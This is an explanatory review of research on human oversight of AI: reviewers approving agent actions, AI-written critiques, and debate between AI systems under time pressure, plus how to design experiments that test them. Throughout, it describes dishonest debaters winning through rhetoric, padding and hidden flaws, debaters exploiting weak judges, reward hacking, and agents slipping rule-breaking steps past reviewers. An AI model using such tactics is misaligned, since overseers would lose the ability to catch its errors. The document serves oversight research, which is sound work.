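An aid that adds alternatives usually adds text too, so it is hard to tell whether people benefit from the information or from how it is arranged. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or rejected 12 requests from an AI agent. Half the requests broke a rule that the user had set.

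In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine by itself, so the reviewer has to connect it with the user's instruction and the earlier copying to see the problem.

Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's instruction and a complete chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but combined the relevant ones into a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and highlighted the steps that showed this. This interface did not indicate whether the request broke the rule.

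| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, which reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 points but more than doubled the time per decision and raised the workload. Rearranging the same facts reduced unsafe approvals by another 8.3 points and saved about five seconds. This second effect is uncertain because only 20 people used each interface. After adjusting for differences such as task length, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

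Nobody in the study had a deadline. Reviewers who spent only 16 seconds on the log, as people did on the short description, would have less than half the time log readers normally took and might gain little from the extra facts. Organising the facts looks more promising for hurried reviewers because it is the only change here that came with both fewer unsafe approvals and faster decisions. To test this, researchers would have to vary the time limit and the interface in the same experiment.

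The connected view did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind with either arrangement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

The statements in the study were always correct, but in real use a monitoring program has to work out which facts to connect. When the researchers tested theirs separately, it identified 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and could not decide on 6. A reviewer who relies on the summary may not search the log for a violation it leaves out. The study did not test this, and Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with summaries that are deliberately wrong or incomplete.

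### Flaws that aren't on the list

The same worry applies to every aid that selects what people see. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) raises the possibility that developers who start from an automated review will develop blind spots. The contractors who rarely added to the model's critique may have had such blind spots, or they may have had nothing to add.

A shared critique could also make ratings more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with a research paper that conference reviewers had rated 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from the same AI critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Four ratings can't establish an effect, and the critique may have corrected some extreme views. But agreement that comes from a shared critique is weak evidence that the raters are right, as is agreement among hurried raters who all miss the same fault.

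Prompts can encourage people to look for alternatives without listing any. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people who were checking an AI's plans and drafts for errors. Those who got "what if" prompts were the most accurate at judging whether there was an error, while those who got prompts about the plan's assumptions did worse than people with no prompt. One explanation is that asking "what if" leads people to think of other possibilities, whereas examining assumptions keeps their attention on the plan. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

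Raters could also list possible flaws themselves before they see the critique. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' study did something similar by asking the chatbot for facts and definitions before asking for its answer. One of them said this helped avoid being "primed into believing false answers". But a rater with three minutes may not have time to both make a list and read the critique.

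A company can test whether a critique makes raters miss other errors by planting errors that the critique leaves out. Suppose unaided raters catch 32% of all errors, while raters with the critique catch 60% of the errors it lists and 20% of those it doesn't. The critique then increases the total number of errors caught only if it lists more than 30% of them. If the AI system learns to avoid the kinds of error that critiques usually list, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that raters with a critique are worse at finding.

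## Whether debate helps a hurried or tired judge

A model writing a critique can leave out the one flaw that matters without penalty. In a debate, the opposing system has an incentive to point it out. If one AI system argues that the gift-card program is correct and another argues that it is faulty, the second can win by describing a card worth 50 and a single item priced at 25. The judge then only has to check that case instead of thinking of it. The system defending the program benefits from exposing any flaw its opponent has invented, whereas a critique leaves that task to the rater.

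Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate protocol in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But a refutation works only if the judge takes it in, which is harder to do in a hurry.

### How hurry could weaken a debate

Take again the unaided rater who thinks of a flaw 40% of the time, confirms it in 80% of those cases and so catches it 32% of the time. If hurry halves the chance of thinking of it, that falls to 16%. Now add an opponent who raises the flaw in 90% of debates. A judge who takes in every point catches it 72% of the time, and a hurried judge who takes in only half of them catches it 36% of the time. On these numbers, debate would more than make up for the hurry. It would do harm only if the judge took in fewer than about 22% of the points. (The calculation flatters debate somewhat, because reading the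 arguments also leaves less time for testing.)

A debate between two fixed positions can also keep a judge from considering a third answer. If the debaters disagree about whether the program double-counts, neither needs to mention that it crashes on an empty list. Both may also argue from the same misreading of the specification. A judge who would have thought of the empty list when working alone might stop looking for other problems once the choice seems to be between two positions. The experiments with human judges provide little evidence about this risk, because the researchers nearly always made sure that one of the two answers was right.

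Debates take time to read, too. Those in recent experiments ran 600 to 1,000 words, which takes two and a half to four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In Wen and colleagues' study, people judging answers about long passages had only three minutes for the whole task. A judge who can't follow the substance in the time available may rely on what is visible at a glance, such as which side wrote more.

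### Debates about stories

The first experiments used people as debaters. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. All could search the story. Some also saw quotations a writer had picked to support each answer, and others saw the quotations with a short argument for each side. The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing. On about half of the questions, for example, people were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with quotations and 72% with quotations and arguments.

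People seemed to be swayed by superficial features of the arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument made people about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and every extra quotation about 4 points, although arguments for the right answer were no longer than those for the wrong one. Of 91 people who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading.

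In a pilot for this study, the researchers tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. This was the closest these experiments came to testing debate under time pressure. Some people had complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, but longer limits barely improved their accuracy. This suggests that lack of time was not why the arguments failed to help. However, the researchers lengthened the limits from one round of the pilot to the next, so judges with more time also had more practice. Even 120 seconds may have been too short to make a difference.

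In the main study, people were about four points more accurate on their last ten tasks than on their first ten. They don't seem to have tired, although practice could have hidden some decline from fatigue.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. They also kept only the better half of their 32 pilot judges. These judges were right 72% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 75% without, a difference that chance could explain. Debate did not measurably help, even with more time and better judges. This may be because judges in both studies could look at the story themselves, so reading the arguments left them less time to examine the evidence.

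In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story. They saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations, which revealed about 3.5% of the text on average. The 19 participants, many of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage (78%, against 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers and often repeated its quotations.

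These judges had no time limit, but each additional round cost them a little. Their score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05t,$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave the right answer and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. The price was low. For a judge who was 80% sure, another round was worth paying for if it would leave them, on average, about 83% sure of whichever answer they then favoured.

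In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. These percentages come from only about two dozen mistakes, but even motivated judges under mild pressure sometimes missed an argument that should have settled the debate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters again, using better models, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges were 88% accurate after a debate and 60% accurate without one, according to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). That gap overstates the value of an opponent, because the judges without a debate knew nothing about the story. More importantly, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate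 as consultants did.

Judges of an unfamiliar story have no opinion to defend, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had views. The judges could not consult the scientific articles behind the claims, so they had to rely on what the AI systems told them. They were more accurate after a debate, but they improved less than people did in a later experiment on more obscure topics.

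### Who changed their minds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people to judge statements about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. The final sample was 507 people in five conditions. Those in the debate conditions read one debate each.

People chose which of two statements was true and rated their confidence, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit meant to hold the judge's attention. One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for exploratory research and gave up when it proved unworkable.

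In the main result, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

| | Started right, switched to wrong | Started wrong, switched to right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

People who heard only one side gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones, and their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After a debate, people who had started wrong were more than three times as likely to switch as people who had started right, so guessing again from a low starting point doesn't fully explain the improvement.

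The gain is probably smaller than 16 points, though. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered alone before a group discussion, and their accuracy improved by 11 and 4 points. Across the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points (95% interval 5 to 16).

An accuracy of 59% is also low for a choice between two statements. In the main debate group, people who began with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44% but were still wrong more often than right. In another condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

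The researchers told judges not to look anything up, so the judges had to decide between two AI systems that each asserted facts. A judge allowed to look things up could have settled the debate about supersonic flight in ten seconds by checking whether Concorde had carried paying passengers.

### Rhetoric in a debate

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater could win votes without better evidence. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, they had one AI debater accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 people in the final sample read one debate, but not the story, and decided who was guilty.

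In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device while the other side's text stayed the same. The side using the device padded its case, used technical or legal jargon, reasoned fallaciously, or kept returning to the facts it had presented first. People chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when it used a device and 50% of the time when its opponent did. The reported effect is half of that gap, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the device (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

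The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates, keeping a version with a device only if it swayed at least one of six AI models and backfired with none. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to devices chosen because they seemed likely to work. The result is no less worrying for training, because a system that learns by winning debates would also select whatever works.

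Noticing the rhetoric helped only partly. The 30% of people who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical device chose that side less often than others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at naming the culprit. People also reported biased arguing nearly as often in debates without a device (49%) as in debates with one (55%). A warning about rhetoric might therefore make judges more suspicious without making them more accurate.

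Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But each story appeared in only one order, so this compares two different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder.

People were right about 52% of the time across all the debates, and about 51% of the time in the 72 cases without any rhetorical device. Rhetoric was therefore not the only problem in this task, since even plain debates did not lead people to the truth. The cases were hard because the researchers had made the innocent suspect the person whom readers of the original story most suspected. No group judged the cases without a debate, so debate may still have been better than no debate.

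### Judges who had time to read

The conditions under which people judged differ a good deal between these studies.

| Study | What judges had to read | Time | Whom the researchers left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Two arguments of up to 500 characters, quotations, and the story if wanted | 90 seconds | Anyone who fell below 60% on easy check questions | Arguments added nothing to quotations |
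| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The same, plus counter-arguments | 5 minutes per judgment | The weaker half of the pilot judges | 72% with arguments, 75% without |
| Michael and colleagues | About 1,000 words | No limit, with a small penalty for each extra round | Nobody reported | 84% after debate, 74% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Up to 600 words | No limit reported | People who failed an attention check or finished very quickly | 41% before debate, 58% after |
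| Liu and colleagues | About 600 to 800 words | At least 61 to 83 seconds | People who read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a question about the story | Devices moved verdicts by 8.6 points |

The studies in which debate helped gave judges as much time as they wanted, and debate did not help in the study with the strictest time limit. This is weak evidence about the effect of time, because the studies also differed in who argued, what the judges could see and what the judges knew beforehand.

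The exclusions matter more, because both studies removed people who went too fast. In Liu and colleagues' study, each turn stayed on the screen for at least as long as it would take to read at 600 words a minute, and the researchers dropped 29 of the 400 participants for reading faster than 400 words a minute. A debate takes between one and a half and two minutes to read at 400 words a minute, so the results describe only people who spent at least that long. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed some at random to balance the groups and others for failing the attention check or finishing too soon.

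Such rules either protect attention, as with a minimum viewing time, or select people who are already paying attention, as with the exclusions in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. Raters with a quota have no such protection, and a company that discarded every hurried rater's labels might have few left. The gains Carro and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to hurried judges.

However, hurried judges are not necessarily more open to rhetoric, because a fallacy or a scholarly phrase can't sway someone who has skipped it. They may still be swayed by length, which is visible without reading and already swayed people who had 90 seconds.

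The experiments provide even less evidence about tired judges. In the two 2026 studies, each person in the debate conditions was fresh and judged only one debate, whereas a rater might judge fifty in a shift.

### Defenders and critics of debate

A defender of debate would compare the hurried judge with the same judge working without debate. People judging claims beyond their knowledge will often get them from a single AI system, and consultancy left people no more accurate but much more confident. Debate at least made them more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. Many of the remaining mistakes also look preventable. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round after the opening statements and after any change of mind, so that the other side can respond. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, and a better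 debater would fail this way less often. If judges become more accurate as debaters improve, as Khan and colleagues found, debate could keep pace with more capable AI systems.

Verdicts that are right only 59% of the time could also still be useful in training if the mistakes were random.

Critics reply that the mistakes won't be random, because training will favor whatever makes judges err. After a debate, Carro and colleagues' pooled judges were only 8.6 percentage points more accurate than chance, and a rhetorical device shifted Liu and colleagues' judges by the same amount. The tasks were different and the match is a coincidence, but it shows that a small effect might be enough to cancel the advantage of being right. Michael and colleagues concede that their judges' high accuracy may be partly due to dishonest debaters not having found the best way to deceive.

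Whether debate helps a hurried or tired judge depends largely on whether rhetoric helps both sides equally. If the honest debater can use the same rhetorical devices, their effects may cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used a device. Even if the effects cancelled out, the judge would have more padding and jargon to read, which is hardest on someone short of time. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by training debaters against judges who read quickly and measuring whether the true side wins more or less often as training continues.

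### Short turns and several judges

Capping the length of each turn is the simplest way to save the judge's attention. An equal cap also stops one side from gaining an advantage by writing more. But it may favour a liar, since refuting a one-sentence false claim can take three sentences. Carro and colleagues did not compare their 100-word turns with longer ones, so we cannot tell from their result which effect is stronger.

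Cutting rounds also saves reading, but it removes the replies that distinguish a debate from two separate arguments. If a judge has time to read 300 words, two rounds of 75 words per side would at least let each debater answer the other.

Several people could also judge the same debate. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 in all, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a net gain of two correct groups after the debate.

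These gains are close to what we would expect if the judges' mistakes were independent. If each judge is right 58.6% of the time, a majority of three would then be right about 63% of the time. The company pays for three readings to gain about four points over a single judge. For training labels, as with quick judgments in general, the company might do better to give the three people different debates.

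Majority voting also lowers accuracy when most judges lean the wrong way. In the two detective stories where people were right only 41% of the time, a majority of three independent judges would be right about 37% of the time. Showing the sides in a different order to different judges would help if speaking order caused the low score, but not if the wrong side had the more persuasive case.

Confidence weighting has a similar weakness. In a pool of Carro and colleagues' judges, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole pool. But among Liu and colleagues' judges, the most confident were right less than half the time.

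Discussion took more time than collecting independent votes and improved accuracy less. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and then discuss it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company with a few spare minutes per debate would do better to collect independent votes than to hold a discussion.

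### Debates that narrow to one checkable claim

A judge can decide a debate without reading everything the two debaters write if the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it depends on something the judge can check directly.

Suppose two AI systems disagree about the sum of 200,000 prices. Each states a total for the first half of the list and for the second half. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and they carry on with that half only. After $k$ rounds the disputed stretch contains about

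$$\frac{200{,}000}{2^k}$$

prices, so 18 rounds reduce it to one. The judge looks up that price and sees who was wrong. Someone also has to check that each pair of subtotals adds up, but that takes 18 additions a side, and a simple program can do them.

Doubling the length of the list adds only one round of debate. A judge with two minutes could therefore settle a dispute that would take weeks to check by hand, if the honest debater follows every step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse how much human attention debate requires, using a measure they call debate query complexity. In computer science, query complexity is the number of pieces of information someone has to look at to reach an answer.

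The number of queries does not measure how long they take to answer. Looking up a price takes seconds, while checking a single step of a proof might take an expert an hour. A hurried judge may also misread the one claim on which the decision depends, and would then have no other evidence to correct the mistake.

Many disagreements don't divide this neatly either. A research plan may be unsound because of how its parts fit together, even if each part looks fine alone. A dishonest debater can also split an argument into so many parts that the honest debater knows there is a flaw but can't find it. Theorists call these obfuscated arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proposed a different form of debate to deal with them.

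The debates that people judged in these experiments did not narrow in this way. One observation by Liu and colleagues supports directing judges to particular evidence. People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But 53 of the 56 people who cited physical evidence had judged the two easier stories, so the evidence may have contributed little to their accuracy.

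The dispute over the gift-card program is easy to narrow. An AI system that claims the program is faulty can name one price list, the output it expects and the output the program gives. The judge then runs the program once to check. A company could require every debate about code to end with such a test, so that a hurried judge reads the arguments only if the test doesn't settle the dispute.

### AI models as judges

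Carro and colleagues tested several AI models, which don't get tired, as debate judges. They used models weaker than the debaters to imitate an overseer who knows less. The results varied by model.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
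| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models were far more accurate than the human judges, probably because the facts were in their training data. A debate gave them less new information, and their scores don't show how well they would judge questions whose answers weren't in that data.

To make the models start out wrong more often, the researchers also instructed some to hold a false general belief. Debate then helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to judge from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its belief may only have been following the first instruction.

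Increasing panels of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve their accuracy either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion, and a copy in the minority was about ten times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. Mixed panels of seven, with different models playing different characters, improved from 58% to 64% by discussing the debate. Copies of one model miss the same things, and raters on the same schedule may too.

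Evidence from training is more encouraging, though also mixed. Carro and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training through debate led to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. They also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who found that training against a weaker model judge made answers to math problems more accurate, but that the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

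Model judges could therefore save people time without replacing them. Reading 1,000 debates of 600 words takes one person about 42 hours. If model judges decided all of them and people re-judged a random 50, they could spend ten minutes on each debate, long enough to check a disputed fact, and finish in a little over eight hours of total work. The sample would show how often the models disagree with unhurried people. A sample of 50 would probably miss a trick that fools the model judges in only one in a hundred debates.

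## How to test whether a protocol makes up for lost time and attention

Most experiments on critiques and debate compare people who have this help with people who don't, under otherwise the same conditions. They can show that a protocol makes judgments more accurate. To find out whether it makes up for time pressure or distraction, researchers also have to vary the time pressure or distraction and measure how much accuracy falls with and without the protocol.

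### What it means to offset a loss

Suppose raters judge whether model-written programs are correct. Each rater has either twelve minutes or three, and some also get an aid, such as a critique. The table gives the share of verdicts that are right.

| | Twelve minutes | Three minutes | Loss from hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Aid | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

A protocol offsets load (here, a short time limit or a distracting second task) if load does less harm with the protocol than without it. The offset is the difference between the two losses:

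$$(70 - 55) - (75 - 70) = 10 \text{ points}.$$

The aid has removed two thirds of the harm.

An aid can raise accuracy without making up for lost time or attention. If it raised unhurried raters' accuracy from 70% to 80% and hurried raters' from 55% to 65%, it would be well worth having, but the hurried raters would still be 15 points less accurate than the unhurried ones.

An aid can also shrink the loss by making unhurried raters worse. If they fell from 70% to 60% with the aid while hurried raters stayed at 55%, the formula would give an offset of 10 points, even though the aid helped nobody. The definition therefore needs a second condition, that people under load do better with the aid than without it.

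A manager may only want to know whether a critique can replace nine extra minutes. In the table it can, since hurried raters with the critique do as well as unhurried raters without it. But raters with both the critique and the extra time do better, so hurrying still lowers performance.

Whether an aid makes up for lost time can also depend on the scale. Suppose a much better aid gave 95% accuracy with ample time and 88% in a hurry, compared with 70% and 55% without it. Hurry would lower accuracy by 7 points instead of 15, so the aid would offset 8 points of the loss. But hurry would multiply mistakes by 2.4 with the aid (from 5% to 12%) and only by 1.5 without it (from 30% to 45%). Logistic regression, the usual method for right-or-wrong answers, compares odds, and on that scale the aid would make the harm from hurry worse. Percentage points suit a company that cares how many wrong labels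 it collects. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

### The closest existing experiments

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned both how much load overseers are under and whether they get a critique, consultancy or debate. A few have combined time limits with simpler kinds of AI help.

The second alien-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because they randomly assigned both the timer and the help. On a scale of 0 to 100, the timer lowered scores by 15 points without the AI and by 3 points when the AI's answer came first, an offset of 12 points. But they deliberately kept the unaided group small, and the 15-point estimate depends on that group. The paper's standard errors give a 95% interval for the offset of about −2 to 26 points, so the experiment can't rule out an offset of zero.

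An offset can arise without any oversight. A person who copied every answer from the AI would have scored about 70 with or without the timer, so by the formula, blind copying offsets the whole loss from time pressure.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found a smaller but statistically reliable offset. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photos showed the same person. People answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. When viewing time dropped from ten seconds to two, accuracy fell by about 4.8 points on the first answer and 2.2 on the second, an offset of 2.6 points.

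The faces had disappeared before people saw the system's verdict, so they could not look again and could only keep their own answer or adopt the system's. Wrong verdicts made people less accurate at every time limit, but the system was wrong on only two pairs per limit, too few to show whether time pressure made the effect worse. Everyone answered alone before seeing the verdict, so there was no separate unaided group.

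The essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues also randomly assigned both time and AI help. Having 10 minutes instead of 30 lowered scores by 3.01 points without the chatbot and by 0.71 points when people had it from the start, an apparent offset of 2.30 points. Of this, 1.05 points came from hurried people doing better with the chatbot and 1.25 points from unhurried people doing worse with it. The improvement among hurried people was not statistically significant, so the second condition in the definition remains uncertain. The participants were also writing essays, not judging an AI's work.

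Other studies varied both things but did not randomise both. Rosbach and colleagues had all their pathology staff work unaided first and with the AI two weeks later, so any apparent benefit of the AI could be due to practice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports an experiment in which people screened job applicants with AI advice under a 60-second limit. The researchers then repeated it without the limit on 143 students, and explanations of the advice still did not help. However, any difference between the two experiments' results could be due to who took part in each.

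### Setting up the experiment

The researcher first needs outputs with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers long solutions with the errors already marked, and notes that such labels are slow and expensive to produce. Some outputs should be correct, or a rater who rejects everything will look perfect. An even mix gives the most information about how often raters miss errors and how often they reject correct work, but it probably keeps them more alert than real reviewing does. A later version of the experiment could make errors rare, since UK AISI wants research on auditors who see a stream of work that is nearly all fine.

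The outputs should also be hard enough that time matters. Hua and colleagues found no significant effect in an earlier version of their experiment, probably because people did so well unaided that the system had little to improve. A small pilot with unaided raters would show whether the outputs are too easy, and which time limit hurries people and which doesn't.

Next, the researcher randomly assigns each person to short or ample time for the whole experiment. This seems less efficient than switching the limit on and off for the same person, but it prevents the timer from affecting later untimed work, as it did in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment. Unaided people in that experiment scored 58 without the timer and 59 with it, so there was no loss for an aid to offset.

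To study distraction instead of hurry, researchers can have people remember something while they judge. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, had students rate how well they understood historical events while remembering patterns of dots and lists of syllables. An earlier experiment they cite found that remembering dot patterns cut accuracy on tricky reasoning problems from 16% to 3%. In their study, load had no direct effect on how far students overestimated their understanding. A memory task that impairs one kind of judgment may therefore have no effect on another, and the pilot should check that it worsens unaided raters' judgments. Gaviria and Corredor also combined the memory task with time pressure, so they could not have told which of the two caused any effect.

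If raters neglect the dots to read a critique, their accuracy may recover because they have dropped the memory load, not because the critique offset it. The researcher should therefore compare memory scores between the aided and unaided groups. Removing people with poor memory scores is risky because they may be the ones whom load affects most. In Gaviria and Corredor's study, students who did worse on the memory tasks overestimated their understanding more.

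The researcher then randomly assigns people to the aid or to no aid, and counts the time spent reading the aid within the limit. If a critique takes one minute to read, aided raters with a three-minute limit have two minutes left for the program, and unaided raters have all three. A company with three minutes to spend faces the same choice. Giving aided raters a fourth minute would mix the benefit of the critique with the benefit of more time. In the alien puzzles, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer similarly got 20 more seconds on the timer to reconsider, and spent 11 seconds longer per puzzle than unaided people. Their offset was also 12 points, but some of it may be due to the extra time.

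The researcher also has to record the comparison set by asking raters, after some verdicts, which faults they considered, as in an audit. For raters who were given a critique, the researcher should count the faults they took from it separately from those only they thought of. The total shows whether the comparison set grew, and the second count shows whether the critique replaced the rater's own thinking. A log of the tests raters ran helps distinguish faults they considered from faults they only remember reading about.

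Finally, the main analysis should include people who answer very fast, although debate studies have tended to remove them. Suppose 40% of hurried raters with the aid stop reading and guess, while nobody in the other groups does. The guessers are right half the time, so the other 60% must be right about 83% of the time to produce the 70% in the table. If the researcher drops the guessers, hurried raters with the aid will seem to do 8 points better than unhurried raters with the aid, and the offset will grow from 10 points to 23. The aid will then seem to eliminate the harm from hurry, even though it led many people to stop reading. Raters who run out of time should stay in for the same reason. A second analysis without the fastest people can show how the aid works for those who use it.

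### Aids that are sometimes wrong

If the aid in an experiment is always right, the results cannot distinguish good oversight from copying. An aid that is usually right is nearly as uninformative, because the few cases in which it is wrong hardly affect the average. Suppose hurried raters are right 55% of the time without an aid, whichever programs they judge. The table shows two ways an aid that is right on 80% of programs could raise their accuracy to 70%.

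| Hurried raters | Right when the aid is right | Right when the aid is wrong | Overall, if the aid is right 80% of the time | Overall, if the aid is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| People check the aid | 72% | 62% | 70% | 67% |
| People mostly copy the aid | 85% | 10% | 70% | 48% |

Both aids make up equally for lost time and attention. But if people copy the aid's answers, the aid does more harm than good when it is right less than 60% of the time. An AI system that learns to produce faults the aid misses could lower the aid's accuracy below 60%.

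For such cases, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes subtracting people's accuracy before they see wrong advice from their accuracy afterwards. For the copiers in the table, the result is −45 points. Liu also recommends reporting the benefit of correct advice, because people who reject all advice would otherwise score well. In one dataset Liu analysed, on judging art, the people least misled by wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

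Liu's measure requires each person to answer before seeing the advice. This takes time and changes the protocol, since answering first makes people less likely to copy the advice. To test a critique that raters see from the start, the researcher can instead use the unaided group's accuracy on the same programs.

The wrong aids should also contain realistic errors. A critique can miss the fault, invent one, or call a faulty program sound. A debate has no single verdict to copy, so the equivalent test is a capable debater arguing for the wrong side. The debater must be capable because one that lies clumsily would make debate look safer than it is. According to UK AISI, dishonest debaters in earlier OpenAI experiments won by using ambiguous language or by hiding flaws where they were hard to find.

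If the aid is wrong too often, raters will learn to distrust it, and the results will no longer apply to raters who use a mostly reliable aid. To account for this, researchers can give different groups aids that are right 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, and compare hurried and unhurried raters within each group.

### How many judgments the experiment needs

An offset is hard to measure because it depends on four averages, each with its own random error. If $p_i$ is the accuracy in group $i$ and $\delta$ is the offset, the number of independent judgments each group needs is

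$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding an offset where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With the accuracies in the first table, the sum is 0.21 + 0.2475 + 0.1875 + 0.21 = 0.855, and $\delta$ is 0.10. Each group then needs about 670 judgments, or nearly 2,700 in all.

Showing only that the aid helps hurried raters takes far fewer judgments, about 160 per group, because it compares just two groups and the difference between them is 15 points. A study with that many judgments per group would have only a 28% chance of detecting the offset.

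The researcher has to test directly whether the aid helps hurried raters more than unhurried ones. With so few judgments, finding a significant benefit only for hurried raters when each group is tested separately is not enough to show an offset. If the aid helped both groups by the same 10 points (from 55% to 65% for hurried raters and from 70% to 80% for unhurried raters), this pattern would still appear about one time in five with 160 judgments per group.

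The figure of 670 holds only if every judgment is independent. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate so that earlier debates could not affect the verdict. With one debate per person, this experiment would need nearly 2,700 people, more than five times as many as theirs.

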